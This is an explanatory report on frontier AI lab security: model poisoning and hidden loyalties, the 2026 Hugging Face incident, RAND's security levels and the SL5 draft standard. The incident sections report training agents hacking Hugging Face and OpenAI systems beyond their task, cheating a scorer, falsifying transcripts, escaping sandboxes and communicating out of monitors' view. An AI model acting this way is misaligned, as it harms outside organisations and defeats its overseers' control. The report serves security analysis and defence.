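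Changing the code or the weights requires access to the company's network. An intruder could alter the program that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning, so that training reinforces the wrong behavior. They could also edit the weights after the company has tested them, though this is easier to catch. The company can compute a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole file, when it approves a model, then compute it again before running the model and check that the two match. This comparison can't detect changes made before the approval.

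A hidden loyalty makes a model serve a particular person or organisation while it appears to serve everyone. Insiders are best placed to create one, since they know which data the company checks and which tests it runs. A hidden loyalty is probably harder to create than a backdoor with a fixed trigger, because the model has to recognise for itself when it could help whoever it secretly serves, and behave normally the rest of the time. More capable models would presumably be better at both.

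### How much poison a model needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make models that train on more text harder to poison. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one and then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

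Putting 250 poisoned documents in the training data was enough to make models of every size tested write gibberish after the trigger phrase, though 100 did not work reliably. The 250 documents made up roughly 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion or so training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. The smallest model trained on less than a twentieth as much text but needed about as many poisoned documents. Attackers may therefore not need to do more work to poison a larger model.

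The study doesn't show that 250 documents could corrupt a frontier model. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the study, and the pattern may not hold at that size. Gibberish is also easy to teach. A backdoor that puts subtle flaws into code might need many more examples, and a hidden loyalty might need even more. The researchers added the poison directly to the data, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters. Later training might also weaken the behaviour. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on the volume of training data for protection.

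### Why tampering is hard to find

Nobody can read all the data. If the 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, about one document in a million would be poisoned, and a team that read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. Automatic filters can check everything, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concedes that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The draft standard would keep outside data in an isolated area until both automatic filters and human reviewers had examined it. It lists reliable detection as an open research problem that may require breakthroughs that never come.

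Testing the finished model has a similar weakness, because a test normally reveals a backdoor only if the test contains the trigger. An attacker who makes a trigger from five words on a list of 10,000 has 10²⁰ possibilities to choose from. A company that ran a billion tests a day would need more than 200 million years to try them all. Researchers can use better search methods, such as looking for unusual patterns inside the network, but a hidden loyalty may have no fixed trigger to find.

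The damage could spread once models help build their successors. A backdoored model that filtered training data, wrote training code or scored a new model's answers could pass the backdoor on without the attacker having to break in again. It might also be able to change more than a human saboteur could before colleagues noticed, since Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. The misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues describe would spread the same way, but without an outside attacker.

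A laboratory can reduce this danger by having an unrelated model check the work. But if it discovers the tampering late, it may have to discard every model it has trained since. A laboratory whose model is stolen still has a model it can trust.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A model in training can also become a security problem by itself. Reinforcement learning gives an unfinished model tools and rewards it for completing tasks, before anyone knows what it will do when it can't complete one. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in training in May 2026 had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. It tried for a long time to get around the restriction but failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note asking other agents to upload it. Neither task was about hacking, but by the end of the month agents were using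 a shared message board and had reached the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during one of the company's training runs. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. Training therefore strengthened conduct that OpenAI didn't want, much as it could have if someone had tampered with the checker, though nobody had. That run contributed to the unreleased research model that drove the attack in July.

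The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It worked out only afterwards that some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. If faulty tasks can go unnoticed in a company's own tests, a saboteur's changes might too.

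OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 used a message board that one agent had set up to ask for help. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on the research model. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, estimates in a summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

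OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained a limited amount of private data, along with passwords and keys for other parts of the company's systems. They proposed a change to the code in one repository, but it never became part of the product.

The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. They replaced a trusted piece of software in an internal store with a version they controlled, the kind of tampering a hostile state might attempt. OpenAI found no sign that any other system ran the agents' version. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. The same day, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control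 of the store.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate what they thought was the right flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded that an automatic scorer would examine their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Most of their joint work went into deceiving this scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

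OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions online, but both accounts describe an attempt to cheat on a test. The agents were not trying to escape or do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, although they deliberately falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators had.

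Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI describes one that reasoned it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and stopped, then went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to give the instruction, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

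These conclusions have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model, and left much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information, although METR says the report discloses any removals important to its conclusions. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

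### Missed warnings and the August pause

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. The table lists the main signs, as OpenAI describes them.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet | The leaders who handled the incident in early July still didn't know about the board |
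| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over the internal software store and caused an outage | OpenAI rebuilt the store, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the store's credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and, a day later, linked them to Hugging Face |

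By 19 July, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had already made it public.

OpenAI then shut down the research model and locked away its weights. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause to the attack and to early evidence that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. Astra was not involved in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was also pausing internal work with Astra wherever its stricter security controls were not yet in place.

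The largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold for longer. Before starting it, OpenAI wanted to observe models in smaller runs, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. It also began to require automatic monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the staff on call in June would have had to justify letting the test continue.

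OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It published the requirements only in general terms, so outsiders could not judge whether the run met them.

### A second pause and the move to safety cases

Weeks later, in September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models.

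On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI proposed changing how it decides whether to train at all. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risks that other safety-critical industries use. A developer would have to explain in advance why the model could not escape, or why little would happen if it did, whereas with an alarm system alone, training continues until something goes wrong.

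OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they may be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. Engineers can test the metal in a wing under known loads, but a new model may have abilities that nobody has measured. The company would also be writing the safety case for its own product while its competitors kept training, so the value of the case depends heavily on who has the power to reject it.

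OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without access to the internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages in which agents can practise browsing. OpenAI had other AI agents try to break out of the new system. They escaped the virtual machines meant to isolate them and found a hidden way to communicate with each other. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and added checks for this kind of cooperation. It intends to keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those would be.

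On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, The Straits Times reports. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company has also reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

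In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may examine these decisions. This is more scrutiny than the on-call staff gave the test in June, but the organisation that wants to train the model still makes the final judgement.

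### Badly configured tests?

Anthropic's models also got out of their test environments. The company disclosed in July that they had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Engadget also mentions reports of misbehaviour by Google's AI. In a separate case that OpenAI disclosed, the testing company Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target's name also happened to match a real internet domain.

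These cases suggest a fairly reassuring explanation, that people set up hacking tests badly and the models did what such tests require. The models in July also lacked protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold once the model had ChatGPT's standard instructions and software around it. The company also estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If this explanation is right, careful configuration and wider monitoring might prevent most such incidents, at far lower cost than defences against a hostile state.

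This explanation fits the incident at Irregular better than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The behaviour had also begun in May, during training on ordinary office and research tasks. OpenAI treats both misalignment and the missing safeguards as causes. Its estimates of what would have prevented the attack come from tests it ran afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

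The conditions will also recur, because companies must sometimes turn off safeguards to measure how dangerous a model is, and people will keep making configuration errors. Containment that works only when nobody makes a mistake is a weak defence against a model that searches for mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as insider threats and say that defences against them overlap substantially with defences against states. For example, training offline would have made both the July and September incidents much harder to carry out.

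Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Containment failed when current models had reduced safeguards, impossible tasks and very large amounts of computing time to spend on them. The incidents don't show that the agents would have tried to keep running outside OpenAI's systems, as Chan and colleagues fear more capable ones might. But OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face, which lost momentum on 12 July when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later.

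## How well laboratories are protected, and what better protection would take

Training offline closes one way into a laboratory, but human attackers can still bribe an engineer, steal a password or plant a device in an office. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out who might try to steal a frontier model's weights, how they could do it and what would stop them. Its five security levels have since become the usual way to describe how well a laboratory is protected.

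### Five classes of attacker

RAND ranks attackers in five classes by the resources behind an operation. The first class is amateurs and hackers who send the same attack to thousands of targets. The second is professional hackers who put moderate effort into a target. The third includes criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, grouped together because a robust defence against any of them takes a similar investment. The fourth covers the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and the most capable countries can run more than a hundred of these a year. The fifth is the handful of operations that those countries give top priority.

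Each security level is the protection a laboratory needs against the matching class of attacker, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with a second factor, limits on who can open sensitive files | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
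| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard, a programme against insider threats | 2 |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage for weights, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, no personal devices nearby | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret information | 8 |

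The number of layers rises because a well-resourced state may know about many unreported flaws and could use them to get through several defences at once. SL2 offers no protection against insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a laboratory at that level. In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, and found real-world examples of the vast majority of them.

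| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Using someone's login details | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the system that controls access | 4 | A hidden weakness in an encryption product |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
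| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Flaws in the software that trains and runs models |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading the signals a computer gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attacking a vendor that holds the laboratory's information |
| People | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

Strength in one category doesn't compensate for weakness in another. If a company encrypts its weights but a researcher leaves an unencrypted copy on an old server, a thief can take that copy. Attackers also look for weak points far from the target. They breached the password manager LastPass through a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

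Eight of the 38 attack routes are probably out of reach for the three lower classes of attacker but feasible for states. A company that plans its security around criminals could therefore overlook all eight.

### How RAND estimated the odds

To estimate how feasible each route was, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies. The experts scored routes from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. RAND then showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them in person. It discarded claims that known attacks contradicted, such as a claim that a certain group couldn't use a route it had already used. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are RAND's summary of their views rather than exact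 averages.

The chance that an attack succeeds can depend greatly on who attempts it. According to RAND's press release, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that trains and runs models, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance.

RAND counts an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so these figures are not the odds of stealing them. RAND also assumes that the target is an average technology company at SL1. A theft that needed three separate steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, would succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). But attackers can try again. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

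The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers. They disagreed much more about states, and about methods that few people outside intelligence services have used. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The estimates are therefore least certain for states, the attackers that matter most to the case for strict security. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

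RAND's 2026 report, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, extends the method to a laboratory's algorithmic insights. It identifies 44 attack routes and defines five insight security levels using the same five classes of attacker. Most frontier developers may already take the measures required at the lower levels, since these closely resemble good industry practice.

The higher security levels are harder to reach for insights than for weights, because researchers have to know a training method to improve it, whereas staff can use a model without being able to read all of its weights. Protecting insights therefore depends heavily on compartmentalisation, or telling each person only what their work requires. For example, a team that prepares training data might never learn how another team scores the model's answers.

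### What the ratings say

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices. She said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state such as China. Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods. It said it did not believe any leading AI developer had reached the required level.

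Neither company appears to have disputed the rating. Proto Thema reports that Anthropic called for more investment in defending against state-backed threats and said that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security, which companies and governments had to handle together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

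A rating of "just below SL3" is approximate, because RAND describes its lists of measures as a guide rather than a standard, and its experts disagreed about what SL3 should include. The published accounts also don't show which measures the companies lack, and the risk depends heavily on which ones are missing. A laboratory might lack only a good programme against insider threats, which would leave it exposed to its own staff. Or it might have left a spare copy of its weights on a poorly protected server, where any competent gang could steal them. Still, Anthropic's own admission establishes that its defences would probably not stop a determined state.

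Laboratories could have done some of the missing work years ago. In May 2024, RAND listed seven measures that it thought companies could put in place within a year but that few had. Companies could:

- keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems
- let fewer people use them
- make the software that handles them harder to copy from
- hire outside experts to attack the system
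- build several layers of defence
- set up programmes against insider threats
- use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a chip's memory while the chip works on it.

Confidential computing was still immature at the time, but the other six mostly needed money and management attention.

Anthropic has since announced further improvements. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, has addressed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is gradually replacing other companies' software with its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described these steps on 30 November, four days before the Financial Times report, so the assessments may not reflect all of them. The vulnerability count is hard to interpret, since thousands of trivial flaws may matter less than one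 that gives an attacker access to the weights.

### The known leaks and intrusions

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed that an outsider had broken into a frontier laboratory and stolen a model's weights. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023, soon after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a model. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how hard it would be to break into their own systems.

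Insights have leaked too. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account, many of them about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, while building ties with Chinese technology companies. His job gave him access to the material. He copied the contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid detection.

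In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI. The breach became public when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 began with outside suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used Anthropic's models for purposes outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic learned of the access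 from an outside tip in April, after it had been open for several weeks, and cut it off within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take any model weights.

Cathedral, a security start-up, carried out the second intrusion as part of Anthropic's programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for several days without success. Its AI agents then got in through business software made by other companies in less than 12 hours. They reached salary information, meeting transcripts and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, but not the company's source code or weights. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

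People disagree about how serious this was. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral sells security services to the American government, so it benefits from alarm about security. But Alex Stamos, the head of security at another AI company, reviewed the findings and called them serious. Some of the Slack messages were about frontier models, and a spy would look for algorithmic insights in such conversations. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that a developer who had left Anthropic in September had publicly criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary services such as Slack.

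None of this shows that a state has stolen a frontier model, but the absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND says most advanced groups that break into networks stay there for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that finds an intruder may also keep quiet, as the OpenAI case shows.

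Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and that one in five such thefts would have become public by now. The absence of reported thefts should then lower their estimate only to about 26 per cent (0.24/0.94). It is stronger evidence that criminals have not stolen a model, because they would probably sell it or use it in attacks, which someone would be much more likely to notice.

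### A design for stopping states

The most detailed plan for SL5 is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group of about a hundred people includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to adopt it now. The first draft therefore concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and influencing chip design.

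The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend several years and up to $1 billion on the operation. They can also use the access to networks and suppliers that their state has built up over decades. The draft focuses mainly on a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, because its models would be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers.

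That makes it possible to take the drastic measure of cutting the research network off from every outside network. Weights would be kept in separate enclaves inside this network, each within a single building, and only code that the company had tested and signed could run there. AI systems could still do research experiments elsewhere in the isolated network. Visitors would pass through double doors that admit one person at a time, and metal shielding would keep radio signals from escaping.

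The draft also limits how much data can physically leave an enclave, so that thieves who got past every other defence would still struggle to get the weights out. A one-terabyte model would take about twelve days to copy over a connection that carried one megabyte a second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes a second. The limit has to apply to the whole enclave, because thieves could otherwise take a small part of the file from each of many servers, as they do in *AI 2027*.

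Such a limit is much harder to impose on a public service. If OpenAI used its full estimated capacity of 10¹³ tokens a day to answer customers, it would send out 40 terabytes a day, at about four bytes per token. A one-terabyte model would equal 36 minutes of that traffic. This may be one reason RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND concluded that companies would need new hardware before they could offer a model to customers at SL5.

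Chips are another weak point because current ones have to decrypt a model's weights to compute with them, even if the weights stay encrypted in storage and in transit. Under the draft, the chip itself would block the rest of the computer from its memory and resist attack by people who open it up. Nvidia's Blackwell chips instead rely partly on a protected area in a separate processor, and the security vendors offer does not cover physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. New security features take years to develop, so laboratories have to tell chipmakers what they need long before they can buy it.

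Staff remain a risk even in the most secure building. The draft sorts them into five levels by what they can access. For the two highest levels, the company would interview candidates and their references and verify what they said. It would closely monitor people with the most sensitive access, restrict where they could work after leaving, and require two people to approve critical operations. Nobody could be alone in a room that held the protected information.

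### Unsolved questions

The draft names several unsolved problems. Apart from detecting poisoned data, the hardest may be connecting data centres. When several sites train one model together, they have to exchange updates that, without compression, are about as large as the model itself. A limit on data transfer that stops a thief from copying the weights would also stop this exchange. Carrying the updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day might work for some reinforcement learning, but the draft calls the idea speculative. The draft also leaves open whether any long-distance connection can withstand an attack by a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series.

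The draft also lacks measures designed specifically for misaligned models. A model doing research inside the isolated network would already be past most of the security barriers.

Many of the forecasters who expect AI to automate AI research think it will happen in 2027 or 2028, before or just as the first SL5 facilities might be ready. If they are right, laboratories will have security closer to SL3 or SL4 when AI research is automated, which is the situation SL5 was written for.

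### What only a government can provide

A company can check a job applicant's references and criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files to see whether a foreign service has tried to recruit the person or is threatening their family abroad. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the strongest private approximation of government clearance, but leave open whether it would be good enough. They say a government could help through classified contracts, agreements to share information and new legal powers.

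Companies also don't know everything that foreign intelligence services can do. Rosen argues that companies need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the American government. RAND also expects that reaching SL5 would take help from the national security community. Government specialists could test a laboratory's defences with attack methods that private testers have never seen, and tell the company which suppliers a foreign service has compromised.

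SL3 requires none of this. Companies don't need anyone's permission to keep fewer copies of their weights and give fewer people access to them. Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories could protect themselves much better and should be required to.

### What companies promise and what the law requires

The leading companies have published policies that call for stronger security as their models gain more dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 because it expected its models to become more useful to people who wanted to cause serious harm. The underlying security standard was meant to stop criminals and most insiders, but not sophisticated state attackers or insiders with unusually good access. This last group could be large, because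 many employees of a laboratory and its suppliers have some access to the systems that hold the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires security controls before the company releases a model with "High" abilities, and also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical". It describes the kinds of controls but does not tie them to RAND's security levels, so outsiders can't easily judge what they would stop. GPT-6 Astra received a "Critical" rating for hacking in September 2026, so the stricter rule already applies.

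Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's security levels. In 2025, it recommended roughly SL2 for models that could greatly help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The SL5 Task Force would set the level at SL5 for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Google DeepMind also said that how far it followed its recommendations might depend on whether other developers did the same.

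The law requires less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is more specific. Each company must name the attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. Whether it must also plan for state attackers depends on what it expects its models can do.

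California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against theft and tampering, and to follow what they publish. It doesn't set a minimum level of protection. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies less time to report serious incidents. A developer with modest defences could comply with both laws by describing those defences honestly.

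Published security policies are of limited use if nobody can check whether companies follow them. Amodei has proposed a federal law that would place independent experts inside AI companies, with the same access as employees, to do this checking. They could determine whether a laboratory had reached SL3 without revealing its weaknesses to potential thieves, though foreign intelligence services might try to recruit the experts.

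## What strict security costs

The case for strict security also requires that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks (premise 7). Guards, buildings and special chips cost money, but the expense may be the smallest drawback. Strict security can also slow research, shut out people who would use or check the models, hide abuses of power and alarm rival states.

### Research at 90 per cent speed

A researcher on an isolated network can't just download software to try out an idea. Compartments can stop an engineer from asking another team a question whose answer would save a month of work. Vetting also shrinks the pool of staff. In *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, his commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks notes that many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries and that many others would fail to get a security clearance. He expects that protecting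 secrets from a superpower would seriously hurt American competitiveness.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner accepts that security measures that slow research by 10 per cent could harm a company that adopts them alone. But he argues that if every American laboratory adopted them, none would fall behind the others. He thinks the country would clearly be better off doing research at 90 per cent speed and keeping the results than doing it at full speed and losing them all.

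He calls this a tragedy of the commons, because each company pays for its own security while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose five laboratories know much the same methods, and a foreign intelligence service has an independent 50 per cent chance each year of stealing them from any one laboratory. The service then has a 97 per cent chance of stealing them from at least one. If one laboratory cuts its own risk to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls only to 94 per cent, but if all five do, it falls to 41 per cent. A laboratory with a model far better than anyone else's has more reason to improve its security even if others don't, since a thief couldn't get the same thing elsewhere.

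A government could solve this problem by imposing the same rules on every laboratory or by paying for the protection. Gekker and colleagues list public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially among their priorities. But American rules don't slow foreign competitors, so Aschenbrenner's argument still depends on how much those rules would slow American laboratories.

Suppose the leading country is L months ahead, a theft would wipe out its lead, and security slows its research by a fraction s. Over a year, the country loses 12s months of progress to the slowdown. If security reduces the annual chance of theft by more than 12s/L, it saves more of the lead, on average, than the slowdown takes away.

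| Slowdown | Reduction needed with a 4-month lead | With a 12-month lead | With a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 points | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 30 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 30% | 90 points | 30 points | 15 points |

Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. A 10 per cent slowdown is easy to justify with a lead that long, but much harder with a lead of four months. He also cites a security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its top priority. Reducing the chance of theft below 10 per cent would more or less require a government project. A company acting alone could therefore accept most of the slowdown without getting the protection meant to justify it.

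The 10 per cent figure is only illustrative. The calculation covers only the lead, so it leaves out the harm terrorists could do with a stolen model and the harm from delaying new medicines. People who think AI is advancing too fast would count the slowdown itself as a benefit.

An intelligence explosion makes both slowdowns and theft more damaging to the leader. In the earlier example, the leader's pace rises tenfold 17.5 months after it automates its research. If security slows it to 90 per cent speed, this takes 19.4 months. A rival that started four months later and works at full speed gets there at month 21.5, so the slowdown uses up almost half of the lead. A slowdown of 19 per cent would use up all of it. But a theft at that point could wipe out the lead at once. Vetting would also slow research less by then, since the AIs doing the research don't need security clearances.

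The burden of some secrecy may be fairly light. Aschenbrenner notes that quantitative trading firms keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. He thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. He also argues that introducing security gradually would disrupt research less than an emergency crackdown just before superintelligence. That is a good reason to start early if a crackdown is coming anyway.

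### Who loses access

AI companies used to publish much of what they now protect. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020. In 2022, Google published measurements of how a model's abilities depend on its size, data and computing power. Outsiders could use such work to find mistakes and develop safety methods. Fist and colleagues want companies to share such general findings again, because the leading American and Chinese laboratories probably know most of them already. They would make an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

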